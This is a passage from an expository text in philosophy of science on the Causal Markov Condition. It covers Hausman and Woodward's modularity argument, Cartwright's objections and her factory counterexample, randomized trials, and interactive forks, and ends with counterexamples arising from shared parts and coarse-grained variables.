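After Cartwright's first reply, Hausman and Woodward acknowledged in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) that she had exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuilt it. Their new premise is roughly that if X does not cause Y, then Y is probabilistically independent of interventions on X. They also questioned her view that the causal Markov condition typically fails when causes act only with some probability.

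Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, raised three objections to the new version. She admired the aim of justifying a method of inference by an account of what causes are, but wrote that in this case the link "is just not there".

One of Cartwright's objections is that the premise is not the claim that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. "If X does not cause Y, intervening on X makes no difference to Y" is logically equivalent to "if intervening on X makes a difference to Y, X causes Y". It means that testing for causation by intervention never gives a false positive. The claim that people can use causes to manipulate their effects is the converse: if X causes Y, intervening on X makes a difference to Y. One could delete step 1 of the barometer argument without changing the rest. Cartwright can therefore reject the condition and still believe that people can use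 causes to manipulate their effects. This is the most damaging of her objections, because it removes the reason Hausman and Woodward gave for thinking the condition indispensable.

Cartwright also argues that causal claims can be testable in the way they want without the Causal Markov Condition. In her 2001 paper, she uses simple algebra to make a similar case about modularity. Suppose each turn of a dial raises a heater's output by 2 units and a lamp's by 1, and nothing else controls either. Each unit from the heater warms the room by 3 degrees, and each unit from the lamp warms it by half a degree. One turn of the dial then warms the room by 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5 degrees.

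Dividing by 2 gives 3.25 degrees per unit of heater output, which is the heater's true effect of 3 plus a surplus of 0.25 from the lamp. An experimenter who knows the surplus can subtract it. If the heater had its own dial, the surplus would be zero, but the experimenter would still have to know that. Separate dials make testing easier, and Cartwright reports the philosopher Arthur Fine's suggestion that believers in modularity have mistaken the conditions that make testing easy for part of what causation is.

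Her remaining objection is that the proof is invalid. Daniel Steel, in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), also argues that Hausman and Woodward's conclusion does not follow from their premises, and adds that it is substantially weaker than the Causal Markov Condition. He blames two features of modularity as they state it.

The first limitation is that modularity deals with variables in pairs. If the earlier pattern of two fair coins and a bell that rings when they match arose with no causal connection among the three, intervening on any one would leave the probabilities for each of the others unchanged, so modularity would hold for every pair. Yet the two coins together would still determine whether the bell rings when nobody intervenes. The Causal Markov Condition rules out this dependence among causally unconnected variables, which no principle about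 pairs can do.

The other feature is that the interventions are "arrow-breaking", meaning that they cut a variable off from all its usual causes, including the unlisted ones. Suppose the barometer's needle tended to stick on stormy days by coincidence, with no common cause. Moving the needle by hand would override the sticking, and the chance of a storm would be the same wherever the needle was set, so modularity would hold. But on days when nobody touched the barometer, a stuck needle would still be a sign of a storm, even to a forecaster who knew the pressure. So we can't find out how a variable's unlisted causes behave when left alone by overriding them.

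Steel shows that reformulating modularity can repair the argument, but doubts that the repaired version offers any substantially new insight into why the condition holds. Closing both gaps would require the unlisted causes of each variable to be independent of the unlisted causes of all the other variables taken together, which is already a premise of the Pearl–Verma theorem. Step 3 holds only with that premise added. Level invariance can still serve as a test for causes, and modularity still describes many systems, though probably not all.

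In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) also argue more modestly, without relying on the proof, that violations of the condition violate widely shared expectations about manipulation. People do not expect spontaneous correlations, in which things vary together without any causal connection. They also expect the dependencies they find during an intervention to be a guide to those that hold without one. The needle that sticks on stormy days violates both expectations, and a meteorologist who came across it would look for damp in the mechanism before accepting a coincidence. These expectations are a good reason to begin by assuming the condition. But someone who concluded after a long search that the correlation had no such explanation would not contradict the idea that causes are useful for changing things.

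### What a randomized trial assumes

Another argument for the condition is that medicine already relies on it. Suppose that half the patients with some disease have a severe form of it, and that doctors give a certain drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rates might be:

| Patients | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 20% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
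| Everyone, when doctors choose | 58% | 68% |
| Everyone, when a coin decides | 70% | 50% |

The drug helps both sicker and less sick patients, but in ordinary practice it looks harmful because the patients who get it are mostly the sicker ones. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug removes the arrow from severity to treatment. The coin is then the only cause of treatment, and if patients and doctors do not know the result of the toss, it can affect recovery only through the drug.

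The trial's designers reason that if the drug did nothing, treatment and recovery would have no causal connection and so would be independent. They are not, so the drug does something. The step from "no causal connection" to "independent" is the Causal Markov Condition, applied to a variable whose only parent is the coin. A doctor who rejected the condition could accept every figure in the last row and still say that the drug is useless and that coins tend to come up heads for patients who are going to recover. Small trials can produce this match by luck, but the doctor would be claiming that it persists however many patients take part.

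Hardly anyone would take that doctor seriously, so the argument does establish part of the condition, but only a small part. The trial requires treatment to be independent of anything it is not causally connected to, but it does not require common causes to screen off their effects from one another. Suppose that chance alone determines whether the drug works in a given patient, and that the drug causes a rash exactly when it works. Among patients who took it, a rash would then be evidence of recovery, much as the chemical is evidence of the pollutant in Cartwright's factory. The trial would still correctly measure the drug's effects on both recovery and rashes.

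Researchers could use a trial to test for screening off by checking whether two effects of a treatment are independent among patients who all received it. This test would rarely be conclusive, because patients differ in age, general health and other ways that usually make the two outcomes correlate within each group. A remaining correlation would count against the condition only if the researchers had measured every common cause.

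A trial in which the chance of treatment depends on severity comes closer to the general condition. Suppose a computer randomly assigns the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, the same rates at which the doctors gave it. Severity is now a parent of treatment, and given severity, treatment is independent of everything it does not affect, as the screening-off form requires. This is because the rest of the variation in treatment comes from a random number generator that is unrelated to the patients.

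Step 3 of Hausman and Woodward's argument requires the random variation to arise naturally, without an experimenter's randomizer. When doctors choose the treatment, the remaining variation might come from which doctor was on duty, which would probably do no harm. It might also come from a doctor's hunch about who was likely to recover, in which case the patient's unrecorded condition is a common cause of treatment and recovery. Randomized trials therefore support the Causal Markov Condition for ordinary variables only so far as the unlisted causes of those variables resemble coin tosses. Experimenters choose coins because their tosses have no trend or memory, while many of the quantities that scientists observe have both.

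### Interventions as variables in the graph

Philip Dawid prefers to keep observation and intervention separate until an explicit assumption connects them. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), he argues that attempts to draw causal conclusions from independences in purely observational data need more justification than they usually get. A graph can fit such data without its arrows showing what an intervention would do, as the reversed graph of the theatre troupe illustrated.

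Dawid's remedy is to add a variable to the graph for each intervention under consideration. For the drug, call it F, with the values "give", "withhold" and "idle". "Idle" means that the doctors choose as usual. F has no probability of its own, because it records which regime is in force and is not something that happens by chance. It has an arrow to treatment, while severity has arrows to treatment and recovery, and treatment has an arrow to recovery. The arrows that are missing from F state two assumptions:

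- Severity is independent of F. The mix of severe and mild cases is the same whether doctors choose the treatment or someone imposes it.
- Recovery is independent of F, given treatment and severity. A severe case who takes the drug has the same chance of recovery whoever decided on it.

With these assumptions, the figures from ordinary practice are enough to predict the result of giving everyone the drug. Half the patients would recover at the 50% rate and half at the 90% rate, so 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% would recover. If the graph left out severity and still had no arrow from F to recovery, it would wrongly imply that treated patients recover equally often under either regime, when the rates are 58% in ordinary practice and 70% if everyone gets the drug.

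Researchers with data from both regimes can check each of these assumptions. A trial that enrolled mostly mild cases would fail the first, and one that gave patients better nursing as well as the drug would fail the second. With observational data alone, the assumptions remain untested, but they are explicit, so a doctor or a statistician can object to each one separately.

The investigator can then choose separately whether to assume that observed variables screen each other off. In a case like Cartwright's factory, one would leave that independence out and could still predict the effects of interventions. However, a pattern of independences in observational data would no longer be evidence about causes by itself, which removes the usual basis for algorithms such as PC.

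The statisticians Thomas Richardson and James Robins are largely sympathetic. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) responds to a later version of Dawid's theory, which adds an "intention to treat" variable to the graph. This variable represents the treatment a patient would have received if nobody had intervened. In the drug example, researchers could learn it by asking the doctor what they would prescribe, then imposing a treatment regardless of the answer.

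Richardson and Robins regard this as a marked advance, because one can then say directly whether the doctors' choices predict the outcome. If everyone takes the drug, 58% of the patients whom the doctors would have treated recover, compared with 82% of the others. The intended treatment predicts recovery without affecting it, so comparing treated with untreated patients in ordinary practice is misleading. Among severe cases, 50% recover whatever the doctor intended, so the comparison is fair once we account for severity. The intended-treatment variable also allows researchers to define the drug's effect on patients who normally get it. Only 32% of those patients would recover without the drug, so the effect on them is 26 percentage points, compared with 20 points for patients in general.

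Richardson and Robins's single-world intervention graphs split the treatment variable into two halves. The natural treatment keeps the incoming arrows, such as the one from severity, and the imposed treatment keeps the outgoing arrows, such as the one to recovery. With suitable labels, these graphs are essentially the same as Dawid's.

The framework leads to a valid proof of the Causal Markov Condition from assumptions about interventions, which is what Hausman and Woodward were after. Suppose that someone notes the barometer's reading and then pushes the needle to some position. For this example the proof needs two assumptions:

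- Given the pressure, the chance of a storm depends neither on where they push the needle nor on where it stood before.
- Pushing the needle to the place where it already stands makes no difference to anything.

Suppose the pressure is low on an ordinary day, but the barometer reads "fair". The second assumption implies that the chance of a storm is the same as if someone had set the needle to "fair" when it already pointed there. The first assumption implies that this chance depends only on the pressure. So the reading doesn't help us predict a storm once we know the pressure.

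The first assumption combines two claims. One is modularity, the claim that it doesn't matter where anyone pushes the needle. The other is that it doesn't matter where the needle stood before, which is very close to the Causal Markov Condition itself. Hausman and Woodward tried to derive this second claim from modularity, and Richardson and Robins assume it openly. The proof therefore can't persuade someone who doubts the condition, but it makes the doubt something an experiment could address. If needles stuck on stormy days for no reason, an observer who wrote down each reading before moving the needle would eventually notice.

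The exact wording of such assumptions matters. In a 2013 paper, Richardson and Robins used a weaker assumption, which allowed the probability of a variable to change with interventions on variables that are not its parents. They now report that this weaker assumption does not generally imply the condition for observed data, so two propositions and part of a theorem in that paper were incorrect.

Richardson and Robins, like Dawid, object to the Pearl–Verma theorem's assumption of independent errors. If recovery is a function of treatment and an error term, then each patient's error determines what would happen to that patient both with and without the drug. Assuming independent errors therefore also means making assumptions about the two outcomes jointly, which no experiment can check because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. The number of these extra assumptions grows faster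 than exponentially, and they allow researchers to calculate causal quantities that no randomized experiment on the observed variables could measure. Richardson and Robins derive the Causal Markov Condition without them, from assumptions that each concern the outcomes of a single intervention, or of several carried out together.

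## Imagined common causes that do not screen off their effects

The proofs described so far all assume, in some form, that the element of chance in one effect is independent of the element of chance in another. The best-known counterexamples to the Causal Markov Condition are common causes for which this assumption is false. Most are imaginary, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes it debatable whether anything real resembles them.

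### Interactive forks

The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagines a novice pool player who tries to sink the 8-ball in a far corner pocket, with a 50% chance of success. The balls happen to be placed so that whenever the 8-ball goes in, the cue ball drops into the other far corner pocket a moment later, and it almost never drops there otherwise. Neither drop causes the other. The attempted shot causes both, so if it screened them off from each other, both balls would go in on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of attempts, but both go in on about 50%. Even someone who already knows that the novice has taken the shot can use the 8-ball's fall to predict with certainty that the cue ball will follow.

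Salmon used the term "interactive fork" for a common cause whose effects remain correlated conditional on the cause. By contrast, Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe that eats tainted food is a conjunctive fork, because the food acts on each actor's body separately.

Salmon was criticising the philosopher Patrick Suppes's theory that an earlier event causes a later one if it raises the later one's probability and no still earlier event screens it off. The 8-ball drops first and raises the probability that the cue ball will drop, so Suppes needs an earlier event that screens off one drop from the other. Salmon admits that the motion of the two balls just after they collide is such an event, but he considers it artificial and thinks a good theory should need only the shot and the two drops. He concludes that probabilities alone cannot define causation, and that a theory must also take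 account of the physical connections between events.

Salmon's admission removes the counterexample to the Causal Markov Condition. The motion of the balls after the collision directly causes both drops, so a set of variables that omits this motion is not causally sufficient, even though pool players rarely describe their shots that way.

Salmon had already introduced interactive forks in 1978 with an example from physics that is harder to explain away. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* (Gillies and Sudbury 2012) traces the controversy over the condition back to this example. In Compton scattering, an energetic photon hits an electron that is nearly at rest, and the electron gains the energy the photon loses. Suppose that the photon keeps a particular share of its energy in one collision out of ten. The electron then takes the rest in exactly those collisions, so the two outcomes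 occur together with probability 0.1. If the incoming photon's energy screened them off from each other, this probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing before the outcome determines how the two particles will share the energy, so there is no variable like the motion of the pool balls to add to the graph.

### The factory, the shopper and the brick

Cartwright's factory has the same structure but involves no exotic particles. Its chancy process yields a sewage-treatment chemical with probability 0.8, and gives off the pollutant exactly when it does so. Neither substance causes the other, and nothing else influences them. Over 100 working days, one would expect these results:

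| Result | In Cartwright's factory | If the process screened off its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 80 days | 64 days |
| Chemical only | 0 days | 16 days |
| Pollutant only | 0 days | 16 days |
| Neither | 20 days | 4 days |

Both columns have the chemical on 80 days and the pollutant on 80 days, so checking either output alone would not reveal the discrepancy. But a town council that trusted the condition would expect 16 days with the chemical and no pollutant, when there are actually none.

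In *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, Gebharter and Retzlaff (2018) add that the two substances go into separate storage tanks. This makes it easier to see that neither causes the other. If someone pours a delivery of the chemical into its tank, no pollutant appears in the other tank.

Gillies and Sudbury quote an earlier example of Cartwright's, in which a shopper has $10 to divide between meat and vegetables. The shopper's state on entering the supermarket determines only the probabilities of spending different amounts on each, but whatever the shopper doesn't spend on meat goes on vegetables. If every whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 were equally likely, the shopper would spend $3 on meat and $7 on vegetables with probability 1/11. The condition would require a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. Gillies and Sudbury suggest a simpler version, in which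 a mother repeatedly divides a piece of cake between two children and gives the larger slice to whichever has behaved better lately.

The shopper example is less convincing than the factory example. If a shopper buys meat first, she has less money left for vegetables, so her spending on meat is a cause of her spending on vegetables. If she decides in advance how to split the money, that decision causes both purchases and screens them off from each other. Cartwright can stipulate that her shopper does neither, but most real shoppers probably do one or the other.

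Conservation laws, which keep some total fixed, provide other examples. Schurz (2016), in *Interactive Causes*, focuses on particles that decay by chance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same idea with a 2 kg brick. The brick falls onto a hard, peaked surface and breaks in two at a random point. One piece weighs 1.2 kg if and only if the other weighs 0.8 kg. If each outcome has probability r, both occur together with probability r, but the Causal Markov Condition requires r². Gebharter and Retzlaff's version is a stone that erodes on a mountaintop until it splits, and the two parts roll down opposite sides. Someone who knows the weight of the whole stone can weigh one part at the bottom and calculate the weight of the other.

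### Why only determinism restores screening off

In all these examples, a chancy cause produces its effects together. Suppose a cause produces both effects with probability r and neither otherwise. Given the cause, the probability of both effects is r, but the condition requires r². The difference, r − r², is 0.16 for the factory and is largest, at 0.25, when r is one half, as with the pool balls. It is zero when r is 0 or 1, so a cause that determines whether its effects occur cannot be a counterexample of this kind.

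A defender of the condition could reply that a better common cause, some further event D, does screen off the chemical from the pollutant. Let p be the probability of the chemical given D. Since the two substances always occur together, p is also the probability of the pollutant given D, and the probability of both given D. Screening off then requires p = p × p, which is true only if p is 0 or 1. So anyone who defends the condition this way must hold that D completely determines whether the factory produces the two substances before either comes about.

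### Looking for a cause that settles the outcome

A more detailed description of the cause may screen off its effects, as it does for the pool balls. "The novice takes the shot" covers many different shots, and the exact speed and angle of the cue would determine whether both balls go in or neither does. Similarly, the brick's exact flaws and the point of impact might determine where it breaks.

Hausman and Woodward have defended the condition along these lines. Cartwright answers that her factory has no finer description of the required kind, which she can stipulate because the factory is imaginary. Gebharter and Retzlaff make the same point about the stone, which might break spontaneously. Beckers has proved that a suitable finer description is not always available.

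Hausman and Woodward also suggest an intermediate event, which they call the firing of the chemical process. Starting the factory makes the process fire with probability 0.8, and if it fires, it is certain to yield both substances. The graph has an arrow from the factory to the firing and an arrow from the firing to each substance. Given the firing, each substance has probability 1, and so do both together, as the condition requires. Cartwright replies that her story contains no such event. Gebharter and Retzlaff point out that the firing might also produce its effects only with some probability, in which case it would fail to screen them off, just as the factory did.

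Real chemistry gives Hausman and Woodward some support here. A batch of any chemical contains a vast number of molecules, and if whether each one reacted were independent of the others, the factory would produce almost the same amount every day. For a whole batch to succeed or fail by pure chance, some tiny chance event would have to determine the outcome of the whole process. For example, the decay of a single atom might trigger a detector that opens a valve. But then the opening of the valve would be a common cause of the chemical and the pollutant, and would screen them off from each other. So even if large-scale events are sometimes a matter of chance, it doesn't follow that factories like Cartwright's exist, because the chance would have to operate at the point where the two effects separate.

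A third suggestion is that a separate hidden cause influences both the chemical and the pollutant. Cartwright rules this out by stipulation, but Schurz gives a more general argument against it, which Gebharter and Retzlaff endorse. The chemical and the pollutant are independent when the factory is idle. If they had another common cause, one would expect them to be correlated then too, unless its influences happened to cancel, which is unlikely.

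This argument is weaker than it looks, because many causes work only in combination with others. Suppose the factory uses a catalyst that is in good condition on 80% of days. On working days, the factory yields both substances if the catalyst is good and neither if it is bad. On idle days, it yields nothing, whatever the state of the catalyst. The two outputs are then correlated on working days and trivially independent on idle days. This would be true however often the catalyst was good, so no influences have to cancel. The argument does count against the less likely candidates, hidden causes that would act even without the factory.

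Finally, a defender could add an arrow from one output to the other. But Gebharter and Retzlaff know of no physical process that could connect them, the two substances appear at the same time, and the arrow would lead to wrong predictions about what happens when someone fills a tank by hand.

### The concept of causation and the actual world

These replies show that people who came across such a factory would usually look for a missing variable, but not that there must be one. Cartwright's description contains no contradiction, and by ordinary standards the process is a cause of both substances. People can start the process to get the chemical, which works four times out of five, or leave it off to prevent the pollution. Hausman and Woodward themselves connect causation to this kind of usefulness.

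They could object that the two outputs are not separate enough to count as two effects of one cause. They have argued that nobody could intervene on one of the factory's outputs independently of the other. This is plausible if the output is the *production* of the chemical, because anything that stops the process from yielding the chemical would also stop it from yielding the pollutant. But it is not plausible if the output is the chemical's *presence in its tank*, because a worker could change the contents of one tank without affecting the other. The condition fails for the contents of the tanks as well, since even when we know the factory is running, the contents of one tank are evidence about the contents of the other. So the factory is a good counterexample to the claim that common causes must, by their nature, screen off their effects.

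The imagined factory is much weaker evidence about the actual world, which is why Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Gebharter and Retzlaff respond that no scientific evidence so far rules out large-scale common causes of this kind, and that a general theory of causation should be able to handle them. That is a reasonable demand of a general theory. But an epidemiologist deciding whether to rely on the condition needs some reason to think that such causes occur, and the lack of evidence against them doesn't provide one.

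Pearl replies that large-scale events have no such causes. According to Gillies and Sudbury, he accepts that some quantum phenomena produce correlations that no latent variable can explain, but says that finding such correlations in the macroscopic world would be "a scientific miracle". He concludes that counterexamples to the condition are relatively rare and that latent variables can explain them away. Cartwright, however, has said that when causes are genuinely probabilistic, screening off is "a very special case that holds in unusual circumstances".

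Gillies and Sudbury complain that Pearl never discusses the shopper or says which latent variables would deal with that example. The shopper's decision is an obvious candidate, but Pearl would need evidence that real shoppers make such a decision before they start buying. His reply also assumes that macroscopic events are deterministic, or at least that any chance in them arises separately for each effect. The physics of everyday objects supports this to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical physics describes no processes that combine chance with conservation laws. In classical physics, a brick's flaws and its fall determine where it breaks. Quantum mechanics does combine chance with conservation laws on some interpretations, so Compton scattering and particle decay are better candidates for actual violations than the examples of factories, shoppers and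 bricks.

The imaginary cases can't settle whether Pearl or Cartwright is right about how common violations are, because inventing more cases would not make violations any more frequent.

These imagined cases do illustrate a practical problem that arises even in a deterministic world. Suppose a hidden catalyst or an unrecorded firing determines what the factory produces. An analyst who recorded only whether the factory ran and what was in the tanks would still find both substances on 80% of working days and neither on the rest. Pearl could correctly tell the analyst that these variables are not causally sufficient, but the analyst would still need a way to represent the system with them, or a good reason to add a particular new one.

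### Two ways to redraw the graph

Pearl also complained that the critics offered no alternative models for predicting the effects of actions. Gillies and Sudbury think this complaint was largely justified when he made it in 2000. Since then, philosophers have proposed at least two ways to model interactive forks.

Schurz weakens the condition. As Gebharter and Retzlaff explain, he draws the usual arrows from the common cause to its effects and marks the cause as interactive by adding an arc between the two arrows. An interactive cause has an "off" value and one or more "on" values. It must screen off its effects from each other when it is off, provided nothing else connects them, but they may remain correlated when it is on. Ordinary common causes must still screen off their effects whatever value they take.

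So in Cartwright's factory, the chemical can be evidence of the pollutant on working days but not on idle ones. To calculate with such a graph, one can replace P(chemical | factory) × P(pollutant | factory) in the usual product with a single factor, P(chemical, pollutant | factory). On working days, this factor is 0.8 for both substances, 0.2 for neither, and 0 for either one alone.

Suppose that on a working day a tanker fills the first tank with the chemical, whatever the factory does. The graph has no arrow from the chemical to the pollutant, so the delivery leaves the probability of the pollutant at 0.8, the sum over the cases in which the factory produces it (0.8 + 0). Finding the chemical that the factory has made, by contrast, raises the probability to 1, and shutting down the factory reduces it to 0. These answers are right, so interactive forks do not make it impossible to predict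 the effects of actions.

Extra arcs make the model more complicated. If a single process had ten possible by-products, ordinary tables would need ten numbers to describe a working day, one for each by-product. A joint table with no independence assumptions would need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. The condition is useful largely because it avoids tables of this size, so a modeller has good reason to add an arc only where there is evidence for it.

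Schurz also shows that some models with interactive causes have no faithful reconstruction without them. An ordinary graph could reproduce the probabilities of such a model only if some variables were independent without the graph's structure implying it. This is a good argument for interactive causes if one accepts faithfulness, but a defender of the Causal Markov Condition can reject faithfulness.

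Gebharter and Retzlaff admire Schurz's proposal but think it doesn't explain why the chemical and the pollutant remain correlated when the state of the factory is fixed, given that their only causal connection runs through the factory. Schurz's theory is compatible with this correlation being a brute fact and with something else connecting the two. Gebharter and Retzlaff choose the second answer because they believe correlations always come from some structure that connects the variables. Since there is no further causal connection, they conclude that there must be a non-causal one.

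They trace this connection to what they call distribution conditions, which are laws or background facts that govern how a cause distributes quantities, properties or parts among different objects or places. The distribution condition is the conservation of mass for the stone, and the conservation of momentum and energy for a decaying particle. For the factory, they suppose that chemical laws allow a certain compound to split only into the chemical and the pollutant together. The dependence begins when the cause occurs, because until then there is nothing to distribute.

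Gebharter and Retzlaff's graph for the factory has the usual arrows from the factory to the chemical and the pollutant, plus a dashed double-headed arrow between the two substances. The dashed arrow follows the same rules as the solid double-headed arrow that researchers use for a latent common cause. Conditioning on the factory cannot block the dashed arrow because it connects the substances directly. D-separation therefore no longer requires them to be independent given the factory, and the original Causal Markov Condition is satisfied.

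The dashed arrow also gives the right result for the tanker. The delivery can be represented by an intervention variable whose only arrow points to the chemical. Every path from this variable to the pollutant has a collider at the chemical, so the delivery and the pollutant are independent.

The three graphs differ in these ways:

| Graph of the factory | Can the chemical be evidence of the pollutant on a working day? | Can it be on an idle day? | Does a delivery of the chemical affect the pollutant? |
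|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary arrows | no | no | no |
| Two arrows joined by an arc (Schurz) | yes | no | no |
| Two arrows and a dashed double-headed arrow (Gebharter and Retzlaff) | yes | yes | no |

The middle column shows a small advantage of Schurz's version. Gebharter and Retzlaff agree that the chemical and the pollutant are independent on idle days, but they explain this with their story about distribution conditions. The dashed arrow is there whether or not the factory is running, so one can't tell from the graph alone that the two are independent on those days. Gebharter and Retzlaff also accept Schurz's argument against hidden common causes, but their story weakens it, because if a non-causal connection can be inactive while the factory is idle, so can a catalyst.

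Gebharter and Retzlaff give another example of how easily distribution conditions arise. A rich uncle has left four million dollars to his nephew and six million to his niece, but a coin toss after his death will decide whether anyone carries out the will. They draw arrows from his death to the wealth of each heir. Given that he has died, finding that the niece has about six million dollars is strong evidence that the nephew has about four million, so the death does not screen off one inheritance from the other. But this example doesn't need a dashed arrow, because the result of the toss is a common cause of both inheritances, and adding it to the graph restores screening off. The example better illustrates how an omitted common cause can make a structure look like an interactive fork.

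The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on a premise Cartwright has no reason to accept. She can say that the factory's process produces the two substances in a single chancy step, and that this explains why they occur together. Only someone who already believes that a common cause must screen off its effects would look for a further connection. There is also a risk of making the Causal Markov Condition true by drawing a dashed arrow wherever it would otherwise fail. Gebharter and Retzlaff reduce this risk by requiring a distribution condition in each case, and conservation of mass is a good one. But they leave open whether some common causes fail to screen off their effects even when there is no distribution condition. Their method might not work for such cases.

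Data analysts can already use existing methods with the dashed arrow. Algorithms such as FCI, which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines designed to allow for latent common causes, should also work when some of the dependences are non-causal. However, they would return the same double-headed arrow for a latent common cause and a non-causal dependence, and Gebharter and Retzlaff say that the problem of telling the two apart remains unsolved. An analyst who found that the chemical and the pollutant were still correlated on working days would need to know some chemistry to decide whether to look for a faulty catalyst or accept that the two substances always come from the same reaction.

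## Counterexamples that turn on the choice of variables

Cartwright's factory violates the Causal Markov Condition because one probabilistic step produces two effects together. The condition can also fail in a deterministic world, just because of which variables the graph includes. People accept the arithmetic of these cases but disagree about whether they count against the condition or only against the choice of variables.

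### Variables that share a part

Toss three fair coins, X, Y and Z, and score each one 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let U = X + Y and W = Y + Z, and draw a graph that contains only U and W. Neither total causes the other, so the graph has no arrow, and the condition requires U and W to be independent. Their actual joint probabilities are:

| | W = 0 | W = 1 | W = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
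| U = 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| U = 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

If U and W were independent, each corner cell of their joint probability table would contain 1/16. But if U is 2, coin Y must have landed heads, so W cannot be 0. The covariance of the two totals is the variance of the coin they share, which is 1/4. Each total has a variance of 1/2, so their correlation is 0.5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probabilistic causation gives sums like these as a typical case where one should not expect the condition to hold. Such sums can easily occur in real data. If a depression questionnaire and a fatigue questionnaire share a question about sleep, their total scores will correlate even if the answers to all the different questions are independent.

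Adding Y to the graph, with arrows to U and W, gives the right probabilities, because once we know Y, the only uncertainty left in U comes from X, and in W from Z. But it is odd to say that coin Y causes the total U when Y is one of the two things U adds up. If parts count as causes, the original graph omitted a common cause, so U and W were not causally sufficient and this is not a counterexample. Otherwise, the graph omitted no common cause, and the condition fails.

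Philosophers usually assume that causes and effects are distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other and no logical relation connects them. Under this assumption, Y is not a cause of U. But U and W can still appear on the same graph, because neither is part of the other. To exclude this, a defender of the condition has to add that two variables on a graph may not share a part.

The dartboard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Common Cause Principle makes it harder to say what it means for variables to share a part. A dart lands at a random point on a board, and nothing earlier determines where. Region A covers 20% of the board and lies wholly inside region B, which covers 50%. The dart lands in both regions with probability 0.2, whereas the probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if landing in A and landing in B were independent. The throw is a common cause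 of the dart's landing in A and its landing in B, but neither the throw nor any other earlier event screens them off from each other.

In another version, the regions overlap without either containing the other. If each covers 30% of the board and their overlap covers 25%, the dart lands in both with probability 0.25, whereas independence would require 0.09. The exact point where the dart lands determines whether it is in A and whether it is in B. But landing at that point is the same landing described more precisely, so it is not an earlier cause of these two events.

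### Other connections that are not causal

Shared parts are only one non-causal source of dependence. Jon Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, lists several others among the possible explanations of an observed correlation. He uses the list to argue that medical researchers normally need evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation to establish a causal claim. Gillies and Sudbury quote a similar list from his 2005 book that also includes local laws and boundary conditions. The examples of meaning and logic below are Williamson's, and the others illustrate his remaining categories.

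| Source of the dependence | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "Has phthisis" and "has consumption" are old names for the same disease, tuberculosis. |
| Logic | "C and D" is true only if "D or E" is true. |
| Mathematics | If a proportion *p* of people answer yes to a question, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*). |
| Non-causal physical law | A frictionless pendulum has 10 joules of energy. Whenever 7 are kinetic, 3 are potential. |
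| Local law | A club's rules require a committee of twelve. If seven members are women, five are men. |
| Boundary condition | A sliding partition divides a sealed 10-litre cylinder. If one side holds 3 litres, the other holds 7. |

The dependence can be weaker than in most of these examples. If C, D and E are independent and each is true half the time, "C and D" has probability 1/4 and "D or E" has probability 3/4. Both are true with probability 1/4, whereas independence would require 3/16.

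Phthisis and consumption are two names for the same disease, so nobody would knowingly make them separate variables in a causal graph. Mathematical connections between variables are easier to miss. One network for interpreting images of the colon included both the mean and the variance of a region's brightness, and its designers found from their data that the two were dependent. The examples that involve physical laws differ from both of these, because the kinetic and potential energy of a pendulum are distinct quantities. These examples resemble that of the brick that breaks in two, and it is less clear that a defender of the condition can dismiss them as a mistake about language.

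### Recording a cause too coarsely

A graph can also violate the Causal Markov Condition when its variables are distinct but one of them leaves out detail. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed variable with one that has fewer values. Suppose a forecaster records air pressure only as "high" or "low". Half the low-pressure days have very low pressure, and storms follow 80% of these. The other half have moderately low pressure, and storms follow 40%. On a day recorded as "low", the chance of a storm is therefore 60%. If an accurate barometer then shows that the pressure is very low, the chance rises to 80%. The label "low" therefore does not screen off the barometer from the storm, though the exact pressure would.

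The forecaster might avoid the problem by using the exact pressure or adding whatever information is missing. Beckers argues that adding information is not always possible, even in a deterministic world. In his example, X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and it determines two other variables, Y = X and A = X. For instance, X could be the position of a dial, and Y and A two displays that each show it. If the graph contains X, the condition holds, because anyone who knows the dial's position knows what both displays show.

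Suppose we replace X with Z, which is 0 if the dial is at 40 or below and 1 if it is above 40. The probability that Y differs from 10 is 39/40 given Z = 0, but 0 given both Z = 0 and A = 10. So Z does not screen off one display from the other.

The new graph still has the right arrows by the usual test of intervention. Setting display A by hand to any number does not affect display Y, so A is not a cause of Y. Y still averages 20.5 when the dial is low and 70.5 when it is high, so Z is a cause of Y. Z is a cause of A by the same reasoning.

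To restore the condition without removing Z, one would have to add some further variable V. The obvious candidate is X. But Beckers requires variables to be realistic, which means that each must stand for a real property and that every combination of their values must make sense. "The dial is at 10 and also above 40" does not. His argument that no other candidate will do can be set out as follows:

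1. Display A predicts display Y perfectly. As with the factory's two products, only something that completely settles Y can screen them off from each other, so Z and V together must determine the position of the dial.
2. When the dial is above 40, it has 60 possible positions. V therefore needs at least 60 values to tell them apart.
3. Every combination of values must make sense, so V can also take all of these values when the dial is at 40 or below.
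4. But there are only 40 positions in that range. At least two values of V must therefore go with the same position, say 10. If V stands for something real, "the dial is at 10" must cover two states that really differ.
5. Beckers assumes that X describes the dial at the finest level there is, so that nothing real distinguishes one case of its being at 10 from another. V therefore cannot stand for something real.

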